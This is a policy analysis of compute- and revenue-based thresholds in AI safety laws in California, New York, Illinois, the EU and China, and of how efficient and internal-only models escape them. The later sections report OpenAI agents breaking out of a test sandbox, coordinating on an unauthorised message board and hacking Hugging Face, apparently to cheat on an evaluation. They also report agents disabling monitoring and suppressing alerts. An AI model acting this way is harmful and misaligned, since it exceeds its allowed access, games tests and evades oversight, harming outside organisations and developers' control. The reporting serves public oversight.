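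Newsom said he shared SB 1047's goals but objected that it lacked an "empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law*. In his veto message, he also warned that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. That objection applies equally to the compute threshold in SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in what it requires of developers, who must disclose how they handle risks but can set their own standards.

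The legislature seems to have known that the trigger would miss some systems. SB 53 includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, which might require further legislation. An earlier version of the bill covered some foundation models below the compute threshold, but the legislature removed that coverage.

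### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a different trigger in 2025. The original version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It defined a "large developer" as one that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. It also covered some models distilled from a frontier model, if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This provision addressed the problem that a distilled model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train the original model.

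Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026. MultiState reports that it follows California on which models are covered, which would mean the distillation clause is gone. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment also replaced the compute-based test for large developers with California's revenue threshold of $500 million in the previous calendar year.

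The advantage of the spending test was that it would have covered the start-up with billions from investors and no sales once it had paid for one or two very large training runs. The revenue test will miss that company for as long as it sells little. But a listed company publishes its revenue in its accounts, while the cost of its training runs is usually secret and depends on the price assigned to its own chips.

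New York's RAISE Act follows California's law only in part. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, the Act gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Davis Polk, another law firm, describes the same two levels of duty as in California, with the heavier one for large frontier developers.

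The Illinois General Assembly sent SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, to the governor on 26 June 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes the act as modeled on California's law. Under the act, a frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model, and a large frontier developer is one with revenue above $500 million. The act also requires audits, which California's law does not, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the audit and framework requirements take effect a year after the rest of the law.

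| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 operations | Same | Same |
| Large developer | Revenue above $500 million | Same | Same |
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits January 2028 |

Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws a de facto national standard, since developers of the most advanced models will operate in these states anyway. That makes compliance simpler, but the same systems fall outside all three laws. The efficient model among the invented systems, for example, is far below the threshold in each. If California changes its definitions, New York's and Illinois's won't automatically change.

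Crowell & Moring report that only a handful of models currently exceed 10^26 FLOP, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If these forecasts are right, the compute threshold will soon cover many models that are no longer exceptional. It would then be mainly the revenue threshold that limits the heavier duties to a few companies.

#### Companies outside the three states

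Crowell & Moring also conclude that the laws apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in California, New York or Illinois, wherever the developer is based. This is a sensible working rule for a model on sale, but it doesn't settle whether the laws cover a model with no outside users. SB 53's definition of a frontier developer mentions neither users nor California, so its wording would cover a laboratory in Texas or Beijing that trained a huge model purely for itself. But a state can normally enforce a law against a company only if the company has some connection to the state.

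For now this affects few of the leading companies. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) counts 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies as based in the state. A company with its offices in San Francisco would struggle to argue that California had no connection with the models it ran there.

### California's 2026 reviews

Two state bodies have been working on changes to California's rules. The Department of Technology is reviewing who the law covers, and the Government Operations Agency has published recommendations on what the law should require.

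#### The definitions

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to report to the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department invited public comments until June 2026. In August, the state's register of agency reports (*Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*) listed the deadline but no finished report, and the department had apparently not published its recommendations by early December.

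Under SB 53, the department should prefer definitions that are simple to apply, that outsiders can verify, and that let a developer know before training or deployment whether the law covers it. These criteria are close to the tests in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. The department must also take into account thresholds in international standards and federal law, and align with a federal definition if this is consistent with the purposes of SB 53.

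Compute does well on early notice and simplicity but badly on outside verification, where revenue does better.

The department's main task, though, is to assess whether the definition of a frontier model still picks out models "at the frontier of artificial intelligence development". The efficient model might well meet that description despite its low compute, so the department could recommend covering such models without going beyond its task. It has less reason to recommend covering a dangerous model well behind the frontier, because the law requires it to identify the most advanced models, which aren't always the most dangerous.

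*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace guide to implementing SB 53, says that deciding which companies should be covered is one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

#### The recommendations of 18 November

The second review began with an executive order that Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, after reports of AI agents breaking out of tests and hacking other companies. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) says the order revives parts of the bill he vetoed two years earlier. The order asked the Government Operations Agency for advice on at least four possible changes: placing independent verifiers inside the laboratories of large frontier developers, having outsiders verify developers' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models,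 and widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

None of the four would change the compute threshold or the revenue line. The proposal for verifiers inside laboratories uses SB 53's term "large frontier developers", so it would apparently leave out the same companies as the current law. The wider definition of incidents would affect the trigger more, because developers could then have to report when a model escapes control, before anyone has been hurt.

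The agency's recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California summarises them in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The state would set baseline standards, and independent bodies would test and verify models throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would need a verified way to shut down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

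The announcement says "all AI companies" would have to follow the baseline standards. Taken literally, this would remove both thresholds and cover even the recipe website's chatbot. The phrase probably isn't meant literally, since the rest of the announcement is about powerful models and catastrophic harm. But a bill would have to specify which companies it covers, and the announcement's summary of the recommendations doesn't mention 10^26 or any replacement for it.

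A cap on recursive self-improvement would also need its own trigger. The relevant factor is how a company uses its models to do research, and a company could automate research with a model trained below 10^26 operations. The existing threshold would cover the companies with the largest training runs, which may not be the ones that have automated the highest share of their research.

The recommendations have no legal force until the legislature acts on them. Hashim and colleagues report that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with legislators, starting in January, to put them into law. The Department of Technology's report on the definitions is due that month.

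## Capable models below the compute line and ordinary ones above it

On 4 December 2026 the AI company Anthropic disclosed that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations each, including some that advanced the frontier. California's definition of a frontier model, which requires more than 10^26 operations, therefore leaves out some of the models it was written to cover. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made the disclosure in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he adds that outside estimates of Claude's training compute have typically been too high.

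Anthropic did not name the models or give their individual totals. "Most" suggests that at least one was above 10^26, and that one might have been the strongest. In a thread on the forum LessWrong, backslashN's *Shortform* (2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov guesses that several Opus models were below the line, while the larger Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, were above it. If Nesov is right, the threshold still covers Anthropic's most capable models, and the disclosure is less dramatic than it first looks.

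According to backslashN, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish clarified that the totals include post-training. The account doesn't mention synthetic data, which the EU counts, or the training of any teacher models, which the EU leaves out. Anthropic also didn't say whether any of the models were below the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

SB 53 probably still covers Anthropic itself, because a single training run above 10^26 operations makes a company a frontier developer. But the company must publish transparency reports only for frontier *models*, so it could release the world's best model at some dangerous task without a report if it had trained that model with 9 × 10^25 operations.

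Anthropic had expected a different outcome. In March 2025 it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26 model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note on Simon Willison's blog (2025). The company's total use of compute did grow sharply. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, Epoch AI) puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A single run of 10^26 operations, which Heim and Koessler (2024) estimated would cost $70 million, would be less than 1% of that quarter's spending.

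Much of the rest goes to serving customers, experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, as the Chinese technology outlet Jiqizhixin reports in *Anthropic Makes a Rare Disclosure of Its Loss Curves* (2026). But a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in one run, even if it did not limit the pace of its research.

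### Why training compute has become a weaker guide

#### Better algorithms

Algorithmic progress is any improvement in method that lets a developer reach the same capability with less compute, such as a better architecture or better selection of training data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, 2025) estimates that efficiency rises about sixfold a year. To check this, Ho and colleagues identified the models that had reached a given level of capability with less compute than any before them. For levels with at least three such models, they fitted a line to see how fast the compute requirement was falling. They consider this check less reliable than their main method.

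Suppose that training a model with a certain capability takes 10^26 operations today and that efficiency rises sixfold a year. After *t* years it takes 10^26 / 6^*t* operations. This falls to the EU threshold of 10^25 when 6^*t* = 10, which is after about 1.29 years, or a little over 15 months. After 16 months it takes about 9.2 × 10^24 operations, so a model with the capability can fall below even the EU threshold.

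The result depends a good deal on the rate. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60 times a year.

| Fall in required compute per year | Time for a requirement of 10^26 to fall to 10^25 |
|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months |
| 4 times | 20 months |
| 6 times | 15 months |
| 60 times | 7 months |

The low figures have more support. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites an older Epoch AI estimate that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a guess of about fourfold a year by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and a study of prices that found about threefold. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. Commenters there objected that developers tune later models to the benchmarks and that test questions leak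 into training data, both of which make later models look better than they are. The author accepted these as important limitations, so 60 is probably too high. Even at threefold a year, though, the compute needed to match a model trained at a fixed threshold falls about tenfold in two years, and only a new law can change California's threshold.

DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, shows what this means in practice. It is a mixture-of-experts model that activates 37 billion parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

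6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute was a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta had released five months earlier, used more than eleven times as much compute, yet DeepSeek-V3 beat it on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. Llama's compute is enough to trigger the EU's presumption of high-impact capabilities and DeepSeek-V3's is not, so the threshold puts these two models in the wrong order.

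If only algorithms were changing, governments could respond by lowering the threshold from time to time, as Epoch AI points out. That would work for a while, but *The Closing Window* warns that dangerous models might eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small, unmonitored clusters, and that compute-based rules would become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough.

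#### Reinforcement learning

When the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI. Since then, developers have found that reinforcement learning can improve a good pre-trained model far more, per operation, than further pre-training.

DeepSeek produced R1-Zero by training V3's base model with reinforcement learning. Over 8,000 steps, the model's score on AIME 2024, a hard American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 10% to 71%. This training took about a fifth as much compute as the pre-training, which would bring the total to roughly 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP. That is well below both the EU and California thresholds, even though both count post-training compute in full.

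Epoch AI's other example is OpenAI's o1, which it thinks OpenAI built from GPT-4o with less than 10% more compute. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest questions in the MATH benchmark, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. This comparison is weaker than the one for R1-Zero because OpenAI hasn't published the compute figures or confirmed that o1 came from GPT-4o, and because some of the gain comes from letting o1 reason for longer when people use it.

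According to Kaplan's post, Anthropic scores models on an index that combines many capability tests, and compares each score with how well the model predicted text after pre-training. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet were practically identical after pre-training but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on the index, as Jiqizhixin reports. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was clearly ahead of o3 after pre-training but scored 137 to o3's 149. Anthropic tested its own models with the best internal settings and OpenAI's with public ones, so comparisons within one company are more reliable than comparisons between the two.

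The effect seems large enough to show up across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on a similar index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. Reasoning models appeared around the same time, and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning. The timing fits the results for individual models, though it doesn't prove the cause.

A regulator could give reinforcement learning more weight in the compute total, for example by counting each of its operations ten times. Nobody knows the right weight, and it probably isn't constant, because the gain from reinforcement learning depends on how good the pre-trained model and the reward signals are.

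#### Distillation

Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, as an example of how much compute distillation can save. DistilBERT kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute used for the teacher. If the same ratio held for a teacher trained with 10^26 operations, the student would need 3 × 10^24.

It may not hold, because DistilBERT and its teacher were tiny models that did fairly simple language tasks, and the savings that Pistillo and Villalobos report for newer models are mostly smaller. But distillation is now standard practice. Meta, for instance, trained its small and medium Llama 4 models with the help of a much larger one called Behemoth.

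Unlike algorithmic progress, distillation requires someone to train a capable teacher first. If that took more than 10^26 operations, California's law covers the teacher's developer, and the state may learn about a dangerous ability before it spreads to models trained with less compute. The threshold still doesn't cover the student or the company that sells it. It also provides no early warning when the teacher was itself below the threshold, as many of the 2026 Claude models would be.

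Compute savings from different techniques can also be combined. The invented start-up matched models trained with 10^26 FLOP while using 5 × 10^24, a twentieth as much. If a year of progress in algorithms cut the compute needed sixfold, distillation would have to cut it by a further factor of about 3.3, which is between the 2.5-fold and tenfold savings that Pistillo and Villalobos describe. This assumes that the two savings are independent and multiply. Epoch AI cautions that researchers poorly understand how such savings interact, but the start-up would need only techniques already in use.

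#### More computation when the model runs

Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that extra computation at the time of use can replace about a 100-fold increase in training compute. However, many methods reach a plateau, after which more computation hardly helps. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that someone who ran a GPT-4-level model with 100,000 times the normal computation might be unable to use most of it, because getting past the plateaus takes substantial research. Newer reasoning models do better, and the same paper reproduces a chart in which a model keeps improving as its computation grows 10,000-fold.

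Cost limits deliberate misuse less than it might seem. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a 10,000-token answer from DeepSeek-V3 takes about 7.4 × 10^14 operations, and a thousand answers of that length take 7.4 × 10^17. One H100 chip at 40% utilisation could do this in about half an hour. That expense would be negligible for an attacker with one hard question, though a company that ran every customer's request this way would soon notice it, as Pistillo and Villalobos say.

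Tools have a similar effect. OpenAI's o3 does significantly better with tools than without them, and Anthropic's Claude Code makes a general model much better at programming by connecting it to files, databases and other software. None of this changes the amount of compute used in training, so a model can become more dangerous after release while its legal status stays the same.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a rough filter

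Sara Hooker, who questioned the scientific basis for both thresholds, predicted much of this in 2024. In a passage that *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes, Hooker called the link between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing", which made fixed thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". One of her reasons was the computation that models do at the time of use.

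Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that a first filter only has to be roughly right. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be the only workable proxies until governments have agencies that can evaluate AI systems well. If crossing the threshold only means that a company must register its model, a mistake does little harm beyond giving some companies more paperwork than the regulator intended. The paper accepts that a law banning certain releases would need a more careful analysis of costs and benefits.

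Since the filter exempts models below the threshold from scrutiny, the defence also depends on Epoch AI's 2025 claim that new capabilities will probably keep appearing first in the models with the most training compute. If that's true, a threshold set somewhat below the largest training runs will catch the most capable models, and copies that take less compute to train will come later.

Anthropic's disclosure is the best evidence so far against this claim, at least for a filter at 10^26. It is weaker evidence against compute filters in general, because a threshold of 10^25 may still cover all the Claude models in question. Hooker was right that hard-coded thresholds would become outdated, but the evidence doesn't settle whether compute would be useless even if someone kept the threshold up to date.

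Heim and Koessler suggest keeping the threshold up to date by using "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its algorithms. They consider this highly promising. A run of 10^25 operations would count for more each year as methods improved. But a regulator would have to choose the multiplier, and under the published estimates, 10^25 would become anything from 3 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26 after one year. That range runs from well below the American threshold to six times that threshold. Companies also use different methods, so an industry-wide average would understate the effective compute of the best laboratories, which matter most.

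### How many models are above each line

More efficient training lets developers build capable models with less compute, which is a reason to lower a threshold. But there is also a reason to raise it, because more models cross it as the largest training runs grow, computing gets cheaper, and companies that were behind the frontier reach compute levels that were exceptional a few years earlier.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) reports that in April 2025 Epoch's estimates showed two publicly available models above that level and about 30 above 10^25. Both papers also forecast future counts.

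| | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch's estimates, April 2025 | About 30 | 2 |
| Epoch's forecast, start of 2027 | | About 30 (10 to 80) |
| Kumar and Manning's forecast, end of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |
| Epoch's forecast, start of 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |

Kumar and Manning's ranges are 90% confidence intervals. Epoch's come from a "conservative" scenario, in which investment levels off, and an "aggressive" one, in which AI becomes very lucrative and more companies train at the largest scale. The forecasts agree quite well, but both extrapolate from the same Epoch database, which makes their agreement less reassuring.

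Epoch's counts of models above 10^26 FLOP may be too high. Epoch has to estimate the training compute of most leading closed models, and if outsiders have typically overestimated Claude's, some of the models it counts fall below that threshold. The median forecast also assumes that the largest training runs will keep growing 4.6-fold a year, but developers that can stay at the frontier with smaller runs have less reason to keep to that trend.

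The number of models that a law covers will differ from both forecasts. Epoch counts each base model once, so DeepSeek-V3 and R1 count as one model. This is close to the EU approach, under which further training by the original provider doesn't produce a new model. California requires a new transparency report for a substantially modified frontier model, so one entry in Epoch's data could lead to several reports. Epoch's forecasts also cover only publicly known models that it considers "notable". This restriction matters more further below the frontier. In 2025, at least 324 models were probably above 10^23 FLOP, but Epoch considered only 156 of them notable. Kumar and Manning note that their count would include a model available only in China, but EU law wouldn't cover it.

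Even so, the 10^25 FLOP threshold will almost certainly capture more ordinary models over time. If 165 models are above the EU line by the end of 2028, most will be far less capable than the best, and the Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities will be wrong for most of them. For example, Llama 3.1 405B, trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, was close to the frontier in mid-2024 and is now quite ordinary, but the provider of a new model just like it would still have to notify the European Commission and contest the presumption.

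Kumar and Manning also try a moving threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest run so far. With this threshold, their median forecast is a steady 14 to 16 newly covered models a year. A regulator could plan for that number, and the threshold would never need amending. But it would miss more of the capable models trained with less compute. If the largest run takes 10^27 operations, the threshold is 10^26, which is above most of the Claude models of 2026, and it would rise further as the largest run grew.

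### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic has argued since June 2026 that the threshold for large developers should be 10^25, Jiqizhixin reports. The disclosure in December helps this argument. By October, a bill Anthropic drafted was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

The main opponent is David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI. He wrote in October that some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill as written would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, and EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* sets out the objection. The largest models take about 10^27 operations to train, a hundred times the proposed threshold, so the rules would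 also cover developers of much weaker systems. Big laboratories could absorb the cost more easily than small ones, which would give them an advantage.

Sacks is right that 10^25 operations no longer cost very much. Based on the prices and trend that Heim and Koessler cite, renting the chips for such a training run cost about $7 million in 2024 and costs a little over $3 million now. Many start-ups have raised more than that. A threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would therefore cover small companies, and more of them every year.

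But Anthropic's proposal is for large developers. If "large" means revenue above $500 million, as in California, the start-up with a $3 million training run has none of the heavier duties. Sacks's objection would then apply only to whatever the bill requires of smaller developers. Under SB 53, they mainly have to report incidents and be honest about catastrophic risk, which is a small burden unless something has gone badly wrong. The word "eventually" in the October post makes more sense, since companies can grow past a dollar threshold fixed in law.

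"Most of Silicon Valley" looks exaggerated. The top of Kumar and Manning's range is 306 models worldwide above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and large developers release several models each, so the number of companies is considerably smaller. Even if the true number of models were twice as high, because the database misses many smaller ones, it would still be small compared with the thousands of technology companies in the area. Many more companies could be covered if the bill also counted the original model's compute against anyone who fine-tunes it. A company with twelve employees that adapted a large downloadable model would then be above the threshold on the first day. The legislation would have to rule this out, and could do so by referring, as SB 53 does, to compute that "the person" has used.

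Sacks's comparison with 10^27 also equates the largest training runs with the frontier, which would have been a fair approximation in 2024. Now that models trained with under 10^26 operations have advanced the frontier, the hundredfold gap in compute doesn't correspond to any fixed gap in ability. A threshold near 10^27 would leave out most of the Claude models released this year.

Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 operations could also miss capable models. It would cover a Claude model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, but the company said only that many of its models used "considerably less" than 10^26, which could mean 3 × 10^25 or 8 × 10^24, and the latter is below the threshold. It would not have covered DeepSeek-V3. Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would gain about 15 months before the same capabilities are available below the new line if progress is sixfold a year, or about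 two years if it is threefold. Congress could easily take that long to pass the next amendment, so the bill would need to let an agency change the threshold without one.

On balance, the lower threshold seems better than the current one, provided that it comes with a test of company size. The extra work for large developers would mostly be more reports on models they already test, and the law would again cover models near the frontier. It would still not cover a small developer with a very efficient model, even a dangerous one, because the size test that protects start-ups from the burden would exempt that developer too. California faces the same choice in its review of its definitions, due in January.

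### When a public launch catches the cheap model

None of the four trends affects a public-service trigger. DeepSeek-V3 became subject to China's Interim Measures when DeepSeek offered it to the mainland public as a chatbot. The Measures would have applied whether training had taken 10^22 operations or 10^27, whether or not the developer had distilled the model, and however long the model reasoned before answering.

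Whether the Measures apply to the start-up that used 5 × 10^24 FLOP depends on its customers, although the model has the same dangerous abilities whoever uses it. The Measures apply from launch if the start-up opens a chatbot to anyone in mainland China. They probably don't apply if it sells access only to banks and engineering firms for their own staff, and they don't apply if all its users are abroad.

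In the EU, a single business customer would bring the start-up under the lighter rules for general-purpose models, but not by itself under the stricter ones.

A launch trigger also works best against dangers that grow with the number of users. An efficient model that gives bad medical advice does most of its harm through a popular app, which the Chinese rules cover. A model that can break into computer networks could do as much harm through a single customer, and a criminal group would probably prefer a private contract to a public chatbot.

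## Systems that are used only inside the company that built them

A model can do harm even if it has no customers, because its developer connects it to other computers, gives it tasks and tests it, often without the safeguards a public version would have.

### How an unreleased model can do harm

The most direct danger is that a model attacks outside systems during a test. Developers measure how well a model can hack by having it attack practice targets inside a sandbox, an environment with no open connection to the internet. If the isolation fails, the model may attack real computers instead. OpenAI's models did this in July 2026, when they broke into Hugging Face. Pho (2026) reports in the San Francisco news site Mission Local, in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also got into other organisations'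 systems.

Someone could also steal the model's weights and run the model out of the developer's sight, perhaps without having to remove any safeguards. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes safeguards while it trains models and experiments with them. Jiqizhixin reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on 30 November that the company would delay pre-training its next frontier model by at least six weeks to work on the security of its weights and on alignment (making models act as intended).

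A model that writes code and runs experiments for a company's researchers can help them build a stronger model sooner, which can then do more of the same work. Ziosi and colleagues warn that AI might eventually automate this research completely. Kaplan writes that because developers are so uncertain about alignment, they must avoid such self-improvement without human oversight. The harm would be indirect, coming from later models that people had too little time to test.

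Finally, a model can escape its developer's oversight by misleading or disabling whatever monitors it. According to California's lawsuit, as described in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Even if an agent did this only to finish a task faster, the developer would know less about anything else it did.

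### Evidence of stronger unreleased models

The charts in Kaplan's December article include three models that Anthropic has not released. The table compares their figures, as given by Jiqizhixin, with those of Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model that Anthropic sells. Lower loss and higher capability scores are better.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 (released) | 0.237 | 179.4 |
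| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Internal model, September 2026 | 0.231 | 181.8 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

Anthropic's August internal model scored below Fable 5.2, but its September model scored above anything the company had released by early December. Anthropic had therefore been at least two months ahead of its own products. The November model scored 6.9 points above Fable 5.2, a larger gap than the 4.7 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Kaplan confirms that the November model is the strongest Anthropic currently uses internally.

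These are Anthropic's own measurements. They show that the models exist and roughly how capable they are, but not how much compute Anthropic used to train them. The company's disclosure about training runs below 10^26 operations was about released models, so outsiders can't tell which of the three, if any, California would count as frontier models.

OpenAI has published similar evidence. Its unreleased November model has a loss of 0.732 on OpenAI's own code, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which the company sells.

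In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) cites more than two dozen anonymous sources who say that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The charts don't support a claim as strong as "far more powerful". However, some of the models' work is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics.

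Mills also reports a debate at both companies about whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, a public-service trigger would never apply to the most capable models. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company's responsibility begins in training.

### The very large internal model under each law

The table shows how each law applies to one of the invented systems, the very large internal model, which took 10^27 FLOP to train. The last column covers the case where the company later decides to release it.

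| Law | During training | While only employees use it | After a launch or sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | Exempt | Exempt | Covered if offered to the mainland public |
| EU AI Act | Probably outside | Disputed | Covered once on the EU market |
| US order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| California's SB 53 | Developer covered | Partly covered: safety framework and confidential summaries | Covered, with a public transparency report as well |

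Whether EU rules apply during training depends on the company's plans for the model, and a company that uses its model only internally can say it never meant to put it on the market.

The two American laws cover the model only because its developer used so much compute. If better methods had let the company build an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations, that model would not be a frontier model under SB 53, and none of the four laws would clearly cover it while it stayed inside the company. More efficient training therefore weakens the compute threshold, which is the only one of these triggers that clearly applies to unreleased models.

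### The break-in at Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could carry out cyberattacks by running them as agents in an isolated environment. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began in May, when agents started communicating with one another in ways the company had not expected. In early July, agents interfered with internal software and caused an outage.

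Later that month, agents got out of the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. Around 1,200 agents had found an unauthorised message board on OpenAI's systems, and about 700 joined the attack, Mission Local reports. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports more than 70,000 messages on the board.

The agents were apparently trying to cheat on the cybersecurity test. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The agents accessed five customer datasets, but Hugging Face found no effect on other customer-facing models, datasets or applications. OpenAI said that the incident did not affect customer data, presumably meaning its own customers' data.

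OpenAI attributes much of the activity in the incident to a "highly capable, internal-only research model". The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells. The tested version of GPT-5.6 Sol ran without the commercial version's standard safeguards, according to Bao's *OpenAI Releases Technical Report*, an article from the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July and stopped all training and use of the research model four days later, but did not rule out bringing it back under tighter restrictions.

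#### What is established and what is only alleged

OpenAI admits in its report that its models escaped their isolation during an internal evaluation and broke into Hugging Face's systems, so the basic facts are solid. OpenAI also calls the models' actions unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the test. This interpretation is convenient for the company, but Hugging Face's account of the motive supports it.

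The best outside evidence on the agents' behaviour is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for the non-profit Redwood Research. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Mission Local reports that their inquiry covered only 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May, and that they agreed not to examine whether the company's safeguards or response had been adequate. So their report is good evidence of what the agents did in that period, but it can't settle what OpenAI should have known.

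The California Attorney General calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had already escaped. No court has tested these claims yet. The complaint also says OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and this admission carries more weight than the allegations. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

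The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but this seems inaccurate. OpenAI describes an internal-only model under evaluation, and California's complaint also places the experimental models in OpenAI's research environment. "Released" probably just means that the model got out. If OpenAI had released the model itself, triggers based on a launch might well have applied.

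### Whether each law covered the break-in

#### China

The Interim Measures would not have covered a Chinese company in OpenAI's position, because running a test is not providing a service to the public. The size of the attack makes no difference. Hugging Face's users were members of the public in the ordinary sense, but they were victims of the agents, and the company running the test had not offered them a service.

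Hu Naying's account of models attacking real systems suggests that this could happen in China too. The country's main rules on generative AI would not apply to a developer whose agents broke into a network, though other Chinese laws would.

#### The European Union

In the EU, the answer differs for the two models. OpenAI had not supplied the research model to anyone, so on the plain reading of "placing on the market" the Act did not cover it. On Pistillo's broader reading, internal use of a system can bring the underlying model under the Act, but OpenAI would have to have put the system into service for its own use in the Union. A test in an American data centre would not meet that condition.

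GPT-5.6 Sol is harder to place outside the Act because OpenAI launched it commercially in July. Under the Commission's guidelines, further changes by the original provider do not produce a new model, so the tested version and the one on sale would probably count as the same model. If the Act regulates the model as a whole, OpenAI can't exempt a version by switching off its safeguards for a test. The Commission could perhaps make the same argument about the research model if it came from the same large pre-training run as a product on sale in Europe.

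It could not have done much about either model in July, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

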